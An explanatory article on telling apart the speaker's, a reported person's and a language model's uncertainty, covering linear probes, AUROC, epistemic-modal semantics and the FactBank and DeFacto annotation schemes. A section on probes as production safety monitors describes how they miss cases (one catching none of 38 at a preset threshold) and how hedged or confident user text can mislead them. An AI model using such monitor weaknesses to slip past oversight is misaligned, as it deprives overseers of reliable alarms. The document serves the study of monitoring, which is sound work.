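# Whose uncertainty a sentence expresses, and whether language-model probes can tell

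## Three kinds of uncertainty in one sentence, and what a probe reads

A sentence that expresses uncertainty combines a claim, p, with somebody's attitude to it. Whoever doubts p or is certain of it is the holder of that attitude. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also be more or less certain that p is true, which makes it another possible holder. Researchers try to measure a model's uncertainty with probes, simple classifiers that compute a score from the model's internal activations. The score is a single number that doesn't identify the holder.

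Four invented sentences share the proposition that the bridge is closed:

- "The bridge is closed."
- "Perhaps the bridge is closed."
- "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed."
- "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it."

In "The bridge is closed", the speaker, meaning whoever utters or writes the whole sentence, asserts that the bridge is closed. In "Perhaps the bridge is closed", the speaker is uncertain. "Perhaps" is a hedge, a word or phrase that can mark uncertainty. In "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed", the doubt belongs to Mary, the reported person. "Doubts" is an attitude verb, a verb that reports a mental state towards a proposition. The sentence leaves the speaker's own view open, and the speaker may know that Mary is wrong. In "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it", Mary and the speaker have conflicting attitudes. "Doubts" also expresses more doubt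 than "perhaps", since someone who doubts that the bridge is closed thinks it is probably open, while "perhaps" marks the closure as possible.

None of the four sentences determines how certain the model is. Suppose the model's input also contains the road authority's closure notice, so that it answers "yes" to "Is the bridge closed?" whatever Mary or the speaker thinks. Changing "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it" to "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, and so am I" removes the speaker's doubt without changing Mary's certainty or the model's. Changing the original sentence to "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed, and I doubt it too" makes only Mary less certain. Deleting the notice but keeping the sentence changes only the model's uncertainty. The three uncertainties are separate quantities, although in ordinary use they will be correlated, because what people say about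 a bridge is evidence about the bridge.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, give a real case in which the model's opinion differed between two texts and the reported doubt did not. They asked ChatGPT in June 2024 to write headlines for two passages of identical structure. In both, a team of scientists believes something to be "probable": in one passage that human activities are the main driver of climate change, in the other that early vaccination raises the chances of autism. Asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim. Its headlines followed suit. The climate scientists "conclude", while the vaccine study "suggests" a "possible link". (The paper uses "speaker" for the person whose belief the text reports, here the scientists, and not for the writer of the passage.)

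The model's uncertainty also depends on the question. A model that has only Mary's opinion to go on should be unsure whether the bridge is closed, yet it can be almost certain of its answer to "What does Mary think?" Own-answer confidence is how likely the model is, by its own internal or behavioural signals, to be right in the answer it gives. It can therefore be high even when the model is unsure whether p is true. One behavioural signal is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch made-up answers. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and computes how widely they scatter over the groups.

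Even when the model is the speaker, how doubtful its answer sounds is a poor guide to this scatter. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two for Llama 3.1 8B and found correlations of 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of factual questions. They define the doubt in an utterance as one minus the probability that a listener would give p after hearing it. That works for a short answer from a single speaker, but for "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it", it gives one number that depends on how much the listener trusts Mary and how much they trust the speaker.

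### Hidden states, linear probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. In models that generate text from left to right, the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Perhaps the bridge is closed", the hidden state at "Perhaps" therefore can't reflect the rest of the sentence. For this reason, many studies use the vector at the end of the sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token, generally a punctuation mark. The choice of layer matters too. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score two-thirds of the way through the network because,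 they argue, the final layers mostly encode the next word.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the constant. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. The following example uses invented numbers and a hidden state of only three entries. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. Training the probe means choosing w and b so that these probabilities fit the labels of a set of example sentences, while the language model stays unchanged.

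The formula does not determine what the score measures. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained separate probes for the subject, the verb and the object of a sentence on the same hidden state at the full stop, and all of them were highly accurate. The labels for uncertainty vary just as much. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted the formula to predict whether the model's answer is correct, while *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a linear regression to predict the uncertainty of human respondents.

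Researchers call w a direction in the space of hidden states. The score depends only on how far h lies along that direction, so two hidden states that differ only at right angles to w receive the same score. Ji and colleagues found a direction without training a classifier. They averaged the hidden states for questions that a model answered while expressing much doubt, subtracted the average for questions that it answered plainly, and scaled the result to length one. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's hidden states made its answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound less doubtful.

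A direction gives one number per hidden state, so it takes at least two directions to represent both that Mary is sure and that the speaker is not. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) accordingly trained separate probes for the beliefs of a story's protagonist and of an all-knowing observer.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three uncertain sentences the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three certain ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each uncertain sentence with each certain one gives nine pairs. The uncertain sentence scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

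The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score dropped by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed score might no longer go off. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports an extreme example from a benchmark for language-model agents, in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases it should have caught. Gao had set the monitor's threshold in advance to allow 5% false alarms.

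A different limitation matters more for determining whose uncertainty a probe detects. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 500 plain statements and the same 500 with "perhaps" in front, and obtains an AUROC of 0.98 on new sentences built the same way. The hidden states of the two groups then differ reliably, but the probe may be responding to any of three things. It may respond to doubt in general, whoever has it. It may respond to the doubt of one particular holder, presumably the speaker, though it could also be the model, which should itself be less sure of p after "perhaps" if it has no other evidence. Or it may respond to the words that usually signal doubt, regardless of whether anybody doubts anything. Neither the training sentences nor test sentences from the same template separate these possibilities.

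The table shows the score an ideal probe of each type would give to the four opening sentences and one more. A holder's doubt has two columns, one for the speaker and one for Mary.

| Sentence | Anyone's doubt | Speaker's doubt | Mary's doubt | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. | low | low | low | low |
| Perhaps the bridge is closed. | high | high | low | high |
| Mary doubts that the bridge is closed. | high | open | high | high |
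| Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it. | high | high | low | high |
| Nobody doubts that the bridge is closed. | low | low | low | high |

A probe for anyone's doubt and a probe for doubt words give the same results on the four opening sentences. "Nobody doubts that the bridge is closed" can distinguish them because it contains a doubt word but expresses no doubt. To separate doubt in general from one holder's doubt, one can swap the attitudes and compare "Mary is sure the bridge is closed, but I doubt it" with "I am sure the bridge is closed, but Mary doubts it". Both sentences use the same words apart from verb forms, and somebody doubts p in both, so only a probe tied to a holder should score them differently.

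In practice, a classifier can do well for an unintended reason. Braun and colleagues tested how well various signals identify a model's wrong answers, and the length of the generated text alone reached an AUROC of 0.686, close to that of much more elaborate methods. When they compared only outputs of similar length, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524. Their own score lost just 1.8 points in the same comparison, so part of what it measures must be something other than length. However, length is only one of many confounds, and the comparison does not show whose doubt the score tracks.

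The closest evidence on holders and words comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They tested methods that use no labels and look for a prominent split in the hidden states, in the hope that it corresponds to what the model knows. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy dropped to chance, and several of the methods had learned to distinguish the two words. When they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, the methods learned Alice's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only after Alice had repeated her view several times. A probe trained with labels is less exposed to this problem, because a word added at random does not help it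 fit the labels. But if every sentence labelled "uncertain" contains "perhaps", the probe can fit the labels by detecting the word instead of the doubt.

The answer may also differ from layer to layer. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares users who say they feel an emotion with users who say they do not. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion word produced similar scores in both cases, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. Emotion is only an analogy for doubt, but a doubt probe could behave the same way on "Nobody doubts", detecting the word in early layers and taking account of the negation in later ones. The paper also gives a reason for caution about test scores. A probe for a character's lasting emotional state chose the right emotion out of 15 in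 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the scenario (chance is about 7%), yet the passages it scored highest in natural documents had little recognisable emotional content.

### Whose confidence a monitor measures

Developers now use probes on running systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have gone from a diagnostic technique to an active safety monitor, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that they already monitor for misuse in production. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. A natural addition would be a probe that monitors the model's confidence in its own answer, so that the system passes the question to a human whenever the score indicates that the model is unsure.

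In a hypothetical customer-service chat with such a monitor, a customer writes, "I'm not sure, but maybe you charged me twice?" The model has the invoice in its input and answers correctly, but the monitor picks up the customer's hedging and calls in a human unnecessarily. The opposite error is worse. Another customer confidently asserts something false, the model guesses, and the monitor lets the guess through. In a request for fiction, the doubt could belong to a character in the story.

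Some evidence suggests that a probe can keep tracking the model's own beliefs while the model speaks for someone else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the model Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. After this training, the model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. Yet a truth probe's scores for falsehoods that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The experiment concerned truth, not doubt, and Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track a related property, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

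## How grammar assigns doubt to the speaker or to someone else

To test whose doubt a probe follows, a researcher needs sentences in which the doubt's holder is known in advance. In English, the verb, its subject and the position of the hedge usually show who the holder is, but in some sentences only the context does. The sentences below about Mary and the bridge are invented, and p is again the proposition that the bridge is closed.

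### Hedges that express the speaker's own doubt

The doubt in "Perhaps the bridge is closed" is the speaker's because the sentence mentions nobody else who could have it. The same is true of "possibly", "probably" and "might" in sentences that don't report what someone else thinks or says, though "probably" presents the claim as likely. We can't infer from such a sentence what another person, such as Mary, believes. She may have watched the barrier come down and have no doubt that the bridge is closed.

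Some hedges express no doubt about the claim they appear in. In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied how doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit talked to each other, and divided hedges into approximators and shields. An approximator changes the claim. Oxford Lifelong Learning's *Textual Example* gives "somewhat" in "somewhat less convincing", from a law paper, and a writer can be certain that some results are somewhat less convincing than others. A shield leaves the claim as it is but changes who is committed to it, or how firmly. Plausibility shields, such as "I think", mark the speaker as less than certain. Attribution shields, such as "according to Mary", make someone else responsible for the claim.

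*Hedged testimony* compares "The corgi splooted" with "The corgi splooted, I think". Both present the same content, but the speaker backs it less firmly in the second. "I think the bridge is closed" and "Mary thinks the bridge is closed" have the same grammar, and each reports that somebody believes the bridge is closed. Yet only the one with "I" sounds like a hedge, and the shared grammar doesn't explain why.

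Someone who says "The bridge is closed" already comes across as believing it, and normally as knowing it. Adding "I think" gives the hearer no new information about what the speaker believes, so the hearer concludes that the speaker can't vouch for anything stronger. But "Mary thinks" adds a fact about Mary, because the plain assertion wouldn't have conveyed what she believes.

This is only the usual effect. A speaker can say "I think the council should repair the bridge" with complete conviction, since "I think" is also the ordinary way to state an opinion. "Mary thinks" can also serve as an attribution shield. If somebody asks whether the bridge is closed, the reply "Mary thinks it is" supports p on Mary's authority. If somebody asks why Mary is taking the ferry, "She thinks the bridge is closed" explains her behaviour without supporting p, and the speaker may know that the bridge is open.

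### Reports of what someone thinks or says

An attitude verb assigns the uncertainty to its subject and shows how confident that subject is. "Mary is sure that the bridge is closed", "Mary suspects that the bridge is closed" and "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed" all describe Mary's confidence, which falls from one sentence to the next. The speaker asserts that Mary has this attitude but takes no position on whether the bridge is closed.

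"Mary says the bridge is closed" is weaker evidence of what Mary believes than "Mary thinks the bridge is closed", because she could be lying. The speaker can add "but she doesn't believe it" without contradiction after "says", but not after "thinks". Words such as "reportedly" also mark a claim as reported, but don't name the source. Waldie's *Nuu-chah-nulth Evidentials and the Origo* treats "apparently" and "reportedly" as relating a proposition to a particular person, the origo, and examines how the type of clause determines who that person is.

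"According to Mary, the bridge is closed" commits Mary, but not the speaker, to the claim that the bridge is closed. "According to" can also introduce a source that has no mental states. "According to the timetable, the bridge might be closed on Sunday" means that the timetable doesn't rule out a closure, and perhaps nobody is in doubt, because everyone concerned already knows from the road authority whether the bridge will be closed.

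A parenthetical report follows or interrupts the claim, as in "The bridge is closed, Mary thinks." Only some verbs allow this. *Epistemics and attitudes* (Anand and Hacquard, 2013) contrasts "John is home, Mary said" with the ungrammatical "John is home, Mary wanted". The verbs that allow it are those whose complement can be the main point of the assertion, so the parenthetical suits a conversation in which Mary's opinion answers a question about the bridge. The order also matters for probes, because the hidden state at "closed" can't yet reflect "Mary thinks" and is the same as for the plain assertion.

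A hedge inside a report normally expresses the reported person's uncertainty. In "Mary thinks maybe the bridge is closed", the speaker is certain about what Mary thinks, and Mary is unsure whether the bridge is closed. Moving "maybe" to the front, as in "Maybe Mary thinks the bridge is closed", makes the speaker unsure whether Mary thinks this. Nothing suggests that Mary, if she does think it, has any doubt.

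"Mary says it is probably raining" follows the same rule, but less strictly. Most likely, Mary hedged. But indirect speech does not preserve wording, so she may have said "I'd take an umbrella", in which case "probably" is the speaker's estimate of how sure she sounded. If Mary said flatly that it was raining, a cautious speaker who doubted her statement might even add "probably". In a direct quotation, such as "Mary says, 'It is probably raining'", the hedge is Mary's.

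### Why "might" expresses Mary's uncertainty in "Mary thinks it might rain"

"Might" and "must" are epistemic modals when they express what is possible or certain given some body of information. On the traditional analysis, "It might rain" means that rain is compatible with what some person or group knows, and context determines who that is. It can't always be the speaker, because "Mary thinks it might rain" doesn't report Mary's opinion about the speaker's knowledge.

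A better attempt uses Mary's own information. The sentence then means that Mary believes that rain is compatible with what she believes. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, objects that this is too demanding. In his example, a guard dog named Fido hears a noise and goes to investigate. Yalcin's explanation, "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs," can be true even if Fido has no beliefs about his own beliefs. It seems to require only that Fido's beliefs don't rule out an intruder.

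Yalcin's main argument starts from Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true, since rain doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining comes across as believing or knowing it, and then denies this. "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds just as bad, so the same explanation may seem to apply.

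The resemblance disappears when nobody asserts the sentence. Yalcin, who uses the version of Moore's sentence with "know", puts both under "suppose":

- "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a reasonable request.
- "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" makes no sense.

The same happens after "if". Anand and Hacquard show that "might" differs from "believe" in this respect. You can imagine that it's raining and you don't believe it, but you can't imagine that it's raining and it might not be. "I don't believe it" describes a person's state, which can be part of an imagined situation like any other fact. If "might" described somebody's ignorance in the same way, the second situation should be just as easy to imagine. This contrast also makes such sentences useful for testing language models.

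In classical logic, "it might be raining" does not contradict "it is not raining". If it did, it would imply that it is raining, which it doesn't.

Yalcin's solution evaluates sentences relative to two things: a possible world w, which is a complete way things could be, and an information state s, which is the set of worlds that some body of information leaves open. Attitude verbs replace s with the information of their subject. If B is the set of worlds compatible with Mary's beliefs in w, the rules are:

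- "might p" is true at (s, w) if p is true at (s, w′) for at least one world w′ in s.
- "Mary thinks φ" is true at (s, w) if φ is true at (B, w′) for every world w′ in B.

When φ is "it might rain", the verb sets the information state to B, and "might" requires a rainy world in B. The result doesn't depend on which w′ one starts from, so the whole sentence is true if B contains at least one rainy world. In an invented example, Mary's beliefs leave open one rainy world and one dry one, while the speaker has seen a reliable forecast and leaves open only the dry one. "It might rain" is then false relative to the speaker's information, but "Mary thinks it might rain" is true. Mary doesn't need beliefs about her own beliefs for this to hold, so the analysis also works for Fido.

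The rules also explain why I cannot coherently suppose that it is raining and might not be. That would require a set of worlds in which it rains in every world and stays dry in at least one, which is impossible. I can still suppose that it is raining and that I don't know it, because this requires only worlds in which it is raining and I don't know it.

Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, explain the same facts while keeping the traditional view that "might" expresses a proposition about what a particular person or group knows. One possible defence of that view is that the context changes within the sentence: after "Suppose it is raining", the relevant information already includes the rain, so "it might not be raining" is false. Defenders must then explain why the context changes so reliably after "suppose", a change that Yalcin's rule makes automatically.

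Schulz (2010) argues that the logic Yalcin builds on his semantics can't handle reasoning from uncertain premises. In that logic, a conclusion follows if every information state that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. A state that accepts "it is raining" contains only rainy worlds, so it also accepts "it must be raining", and the inference counts as valid. But someone who is 80% confident of rain need not be 80% confident that it must be raining. The objection is serious for a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, but less so for the claim about holders, because one can accept that "thinks" supplies Mary's information to "might" without accepting Yalcin's definition of a valid argument.

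*A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Stephenson, 2007) directly represents the person whose uncertainty a sentence expresses. In this account, sentences are true relative to a world, a time and a person called the judge. Stephenson borrows the judge from Lasersohn's *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, which uses it for words such as "fun" and "tasty", where it matters whose taste counts. "Might p" is true for a judge if p is compatible with what that judge knows in that world at that time, and "think" always makes its subject the judge.

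Stephenson's evidence includes disagreements. In one, Sam is asked where Bill is and says that Bill might be in his office. Sue replies, "No, he can't be. He never works on Fridays." If Sam were only describing his own knowledge, his description would be accurate and Sue would have no reason to say no. In Stephenson's account, Sam can assert the sentence if it is true with himself as judge, but he is proposing it for the whole conversation. If the others accept it, it holds with all of them as judge, and the doubt it expresses is the group's as well as Sam's.

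The Fido example is still awkward for Stephenson. Under her rule, the sentence first describes what the subject believes about their own knowledge. She then reduces this to the simpler meaning by assuming that believing something is the same as believing that one knows it. That is a strong assumption even for people, who often believe things they would not claim to know. Yalcin's rule gives the simpler meaning without this assumption.

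She also holds that "might" after "thinks" must express the uncertainty of the subject of "thinks." If Sam knows what is in his dog's bowl, he can't say "I think it might be table scraps" to express the dog's uncertainty. Anand and Hacquard give a counterexample, which they take from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Several people are betting on whom the evidence in a locked filing cabinet will identify as Philip Boyes's killer. Harriet, who knows she is innocent, says, "I think I might have killed him." She means that the evidence in the cabinet may leave her among the suspects.

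Even without an attitude verb, "might" can express someone else's doubt. In an example Stephenson discusses, Ann is preparing a surprise party for Bill, sees a bus he often takes, and hides. Bill, who is watching her, explains to a friend, "I might be on that bus." Bill knows where he is, so the uncertainty is Ann's. Stephenson suggests that the sentence is short for "Ann is hiding because I might be on that bus", and that "because" can make Ann the judge. As evidence, she notes that the reading disappears in "I think I might be on that bus". Some speakers reject even Bill's original sentence. Craige Roberts offers a more general account, in which an epistemic modal depends on an agent at a particular time whose beliefs are under discussion. Her account covers Ann's case without assuming any missing words, but it also means that grammar alone doesn't always identify who is uncertain.

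### Which verbs accept "might" and "must"

"Mary thinks it must be raining" is fine, but "Mary wants it to have to be raining" is very odd if "have to" expresses certainty. Anand and Hacquard tested such combinations in French, Italian and Spanish, because English "must" can't occur in an infinitive. They asked 63 speakers to rate sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Sentences containing "might" or "must" averaged 6.2 with verbs of belief and assertion, such as "think" and "say", 5.8 with verbs such as "realise", and 2.7 with verbs such as "want" and "demand".

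Their explanation builds on Yalcin's semantics. "Think" and "say" describe how things are according to someone, and so supply the information required to interpret the modal. "Want" compares possibilities by how desirable they are and supplies no such information. Someone can want the bridge to be closed whether they think that is likely or unlikely.

"Hope", "fear" and "doubt" fall in between. "Might" averaged 5.0 after "hope" and "fear" and 6.1 after "doubt", while "must" averaged 2.6 after the first two and 3.1 after "doubt". Anand and Hacquard argue that these verbs require the holder to consider both p and not-p possible. "Must p" would mean that the holder's beliefs rule out not-p, which contradicts this requirement. "Might p" repeats something the verb already conveys. On their analysis, "Mary doubts that the bridge might be closed" therefore expresses about as much doubt as "Mary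 doubts that the bridge is closed", even though it adds a second word associated with uncertainty.

The pattern has exceptions. Some speakers accept "must" after "doubt" when they are correcting somebody's words, as in "She MIGHT be the murderer, but I doubt that she MUST be". Verbs can also include possibility in their own meaning. In *Slovenian 'Dopuščati' and the Semantics of Epistemic Modals*, Močnik analyses a Slovenian verb that means "to allow for the possibility that" and uses it to argue for a different account of where epistemic modals can occur under verbs of belief.

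### Cases in which the holder or the degree is easy to misjudge

A person "in doubt" is undecided, but one who doubts that p leans towards not-p. According to Anand and Hacquard, somebody who doubts that it is raining considers rain less likely than no rain, but still possible. Whether doubt requires this possibility is debatable, because one can say "John doubts that she's the murderer. In fact, he's certain she's innocent." They reply that "in fact" retracts the weaker statement, and point out that "John doubts that she's the murderer because he is certain she's innocent" sounds wrong. Either way, doubting that p involves leaning towards not-p. "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed" and "Mary isn't sure whether the bridge is closed" therefore differ in degree, and labelling both "uncertain" would lose that difference.

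The sentence "Perhaps Mary doubts it" expresses two attitudes to two different propositions. The speaker thinks it possible that Mary doubts the claim, and Mary, if that guess is right, thinks the claim unlikely. The speaker's own opinion of the claim is left open, so the speaker could add "but I'm certain of it". An annotator who can record only one holder and one degree of certainty will miss one of the two attitudes.

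Taken literally, "Mary doesn't think the bridge is closed" means only that Mary lacks that belief, so it would be true even if she had never heard of the bridge. Listeners normally take it to mean that she thinks the bridge is open. Linguists call this neg-raising, because the negation seems to belong to the clause about the bridge. It depends on the verb. "Mary didn't say the bridge was closed" does not suggest that she said it was open. With "I" as the subject, the sentence becomes a hedged denial, so "I don't think the bridge is closed" is a common way to say that it is probably open.

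"Mary knows that the bridge is closed" commits both Mary and the speaker to the claim that the bridge is closed. Verbs that commit the speaker to their complement are called factive, and the commitment remains under negation. "Mary doesn't know that the bridge is closed" still conveys that it is closed, while Mary may be undecided or may be certain that it is open. With "whether" instead of "that", "Mary doesn't know whether the bridge is closed" doesn't commit the speaker either way. In the first person, however, "I don't know that the bridge is closed" can hardly presuppose that it is closed, and people use it to express reservations about whether it is.

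**"I thought".** In "I thought the bridge was closed", the holder is the speaker at an earlier time. The sentence often suggests that the speaker has since learned otherwise, particularly with stress on "thought", but the speaker can cancel this suggestion, as in "I thought the bridge was closed, and I was right". A speaker who still half believes the bridge is closed can also use the sentence to politely challenge somebody who has just said it is open. Identifying a holder therefore requires a time as well as a name, and both Stephenson's semantics and Roberts's account include a time.

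**Free indirect speech.** Novelists often present a character's thoughts without a reporting verb: "Mary stopped at the barrier. Perhaps the bridge was closed. Now she would be late." No verb makes Mary the subject of a thought, but "perhaps" expresses her doubt, and "now" refers to her present even though the story is told in the past tense. Roberts's idea fits this case well, because Mary's beliefs are under discussion. Read on its own, however, "Perhaps the bridge was closed" would express the narrator's doubt, so the sentence alone may not contain the information that a label or probe needs to identify the holder.

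The table gives the usual reading of each construction. Where a sentence has two layers, the degrees are in the same order as the holders.

| Construction | Holder | Degree | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps the bridge is closed. | speaker | possible | p is possible |
| I think the bridge is closed. | speaker | probable | p, with less than full backing |
| Mary thinks the bridge is closed. | Mary | probable to certain | Mary believes p; p itself is open |
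| Mary says the bridge is closed. | Mary, if sincere | certain | Mary said so; p is open |
| According to Mary, the bridge is closed. | Mary | certain | p is Mary's claim; p is open |
| The bridge is closed, Mary thinks. | Mary | probable to certain | Mary believes p; often some support for p |
| Mary thinks maybe the bridge is closed. | Mary | possible | Mary considers p possible; p is open |
| Mary says the bridge is probably closed. | usually Mary | probable | Mary said something to that effect; p is open |
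| Mary doubts that the bridge is closed. | Mary | doubtful | Mary leans towards not-p; p is open |
| Perhaps Mary doubts that the bridge is closed. | speaker, about Mary; Mary, about p | possible; doubtful | Mary may doubt p; p is open |
| Mary doesn't think the bridge is closed. | Mary | doubtful | Mary leans towards not-p; p is open |
| Mary knows that the bridge is closed. | Mary and speaker | certain | p |
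| Mary doesn't know that the bridge is closed. | Mary; speaker | open; certain | p |
| I thought the bridge was closed. | speaker, earlier | probable to certain at the time | an earlier belief in p; often suggests not-p now |
| Mary stopped. Perhaps the bridge was closed. (free indirect speech) | Mary | possible | Mary considered p possible; p is open |

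## Corpora that record who holds each belief

Researchers can write test sentences whose belief holder is known, or find them in a corpus of hand-labelled texts. Most corpora that mark uncertainty don't record whose it is. One exception is FactBank, which Saurí and Pustejovsky presented in *FactBank* (2009). It contains 208 news reports and around 9,500 labelled events, according to the *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009).

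### One label for each holder

FactBank calls the speaker the author and any holder a source. Its labels apply to events, which include states such as the bridge being closed. Annotators label each event once for every source whose view of it is at issue.

The author is always a source. A source-introducing predicate, a word that expresses somebody's view of whether an event is real, adds another. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) lists words for saying, knowing, believing, doubting, perceiving, proving and inferring, along with reactions such as "regret". "Want" doesn't qualify, because wanting the bridge closed doesn't involve a view on whether it is closed.

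Readers learn Mary's view only through the speaker, so FactBank labels it as the view of "Mary according to the author". These chains of sources can be longer, as in this example from *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008): "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy". The leaders present it as certain that everything was OK, the newspaper Izvestiya presents it as certainly false, and the author takes no position, so the same event has three different labels.

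Each label combines a degree of certainty, which is certain (CT), probable (PR) or possible (PS), with a positive or negative polarity. "Perhaps the bridge is closed" is PS+ for the speaker. "Mary doubts that the bridge is closed" should be PR− for Mary, who thinks it is probably open. In "John knows whether Mary came", John gets CTu because he is certain, but we can't tell from the sentence whether he thinks she came. Uu means that the source is uncommitted.

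To choose between degrees of certainty, annotators check which continuations make sense. "The bridge may be closed, but it probably isn't" is fine, while "The bridge is probably closed, but it probably isn't" is a contradiction, so "may" and "probably" need different values. Even the weaker continuation "but it's possible that it isn't" contradicts a claim stated as certain. If the source is uncommitted, the speaker can go on to say either that the event happened or that it didn't.

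Saurí's guidelines include a full annotation of "He does not think she followed the rules." For each event, the annotator removes the negation and then decides whether the resulting positive statement holds according to the source. Without this step, an annotator might mark "does not think" as CT+ because it is a fact that he doesn't think so.

| Positive statement | Source | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
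| He thinks she followed the rules. | author | CT− | He certainly doesn't think this. |
| She followed the rules. | author | Uu | The author takes no position. |
| She followed the rules. | he, according to the author | PR− | He thinks she probably didn't. |

The last row reflects neg-raising, the usual reading of "doesn't think". The guidelines are less consistent about how much certainty "think" expresses. They assign CT− to the experts in "Many experts thought it would not be modified soon", but only PR− to the speaker of "I think it's not going to change".

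Uu is harder to use in a study of doubt because it applies whether the source doesn't know if the event happened, is unaware of the question, or hasn't taken a position. In "John does not know whether Mary came", both John and the author get Uu, although John is uncertain and the author may know whether Mary came. The other labels also record what a source presents as true rather than what the source privately believes, so if Mary says that the bridge is closed, she gets CT+ even if she is lying.

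FactBank's annotators judge each sentence in isolation, without using what they know about the world, and treat all sources as equally reliable. If a quotation has no reporting verb in its own sentence, they add a placeholder source. Free indirect speech gets no placeholder, so "Perhaps the bridge was closed" would always count as the author's doubt. FactBank also has no field for when someone held a view, which it would need for "I thought the bridge was closed".

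### How DeFacto carries the values through embedded clauses

In *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (2012), Saurí and Pustejovsky turn this scheme into a program called DeFacto. It contains no trained classifier. It has a dictionary of 646 words that take an event as their complement, and it applies the entries from the main clause downwards. For each source-introducing predicate, the dictionary gives one value for the speaker and one for the reported person:

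| "Mary … that p" | Speaker's value for p | Mary's value for p |
|---|---|---|
| says | Uu | CT+ |
| denies | Uu | CT− |
| supposes | Uu | PR+ |
| knows | CT+ | CT+ |
| forgets | CT+ | Uu |
| pretends | CT− | CT+ |

Negation changes the values. After "doesn't know that", the speaker's value remains CT+ but Mary's becomes Uu, and after "didn't say that", both are Uu.

Saurí and Pustejovsky illustrate the procedure with "Mia may not be aware that Joe knows Paul is the father":

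1. DeFacto assumes that authors believe what they write, so it starts with CT+ for the author.
2. "May" lowers this to PS+, and "not" turns it into PS−. When the program reaches "be aware", it records PS− for the author, who considers it possible that Mia isn't aware.
3. "Be aware" introduces Mia as a source. It behaves like "know", and its entry for a negated, uncertain context gives CT+ to the author and Uu to Mia. These are the values for the event of Joe's knowing.
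4. "Knows" introduces Joe, and the program has to decide through whom the reader learns his view. Mia can't be that person, because she is uncommitted on whether Joe knows anything, so it has to be the author. The entry for "know" then gives CT+ to both the author and Joe for the event of Paul's being the father. Mia gets Uu, and so does "Joe according to Mia".

Joe appears twice in the last step because every new source combines with all the sources already present. If Sₙ is the set of sources after n source-introducing predicates, and sₙ is the newest source, then

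Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ {sₙ according to z : z in Sₙ₋₁}

The number of sources doubles with each predicate, so there are 2ⁿ sources after n predicates. Most of the extra sources are assigned Uu, but distinguishing between them matters when Mia is wrong about what Joe thinks.

A hedge changes the value it inherits from the clause above, but it doesn't always add doubt. In "Koenig denies that Freidin may have left the country", Koenig's value for the departure is CT−, because denying that something may have happened rules it out. If "suspects" replaces "denies", his value is PS+, which means he is in doubt.

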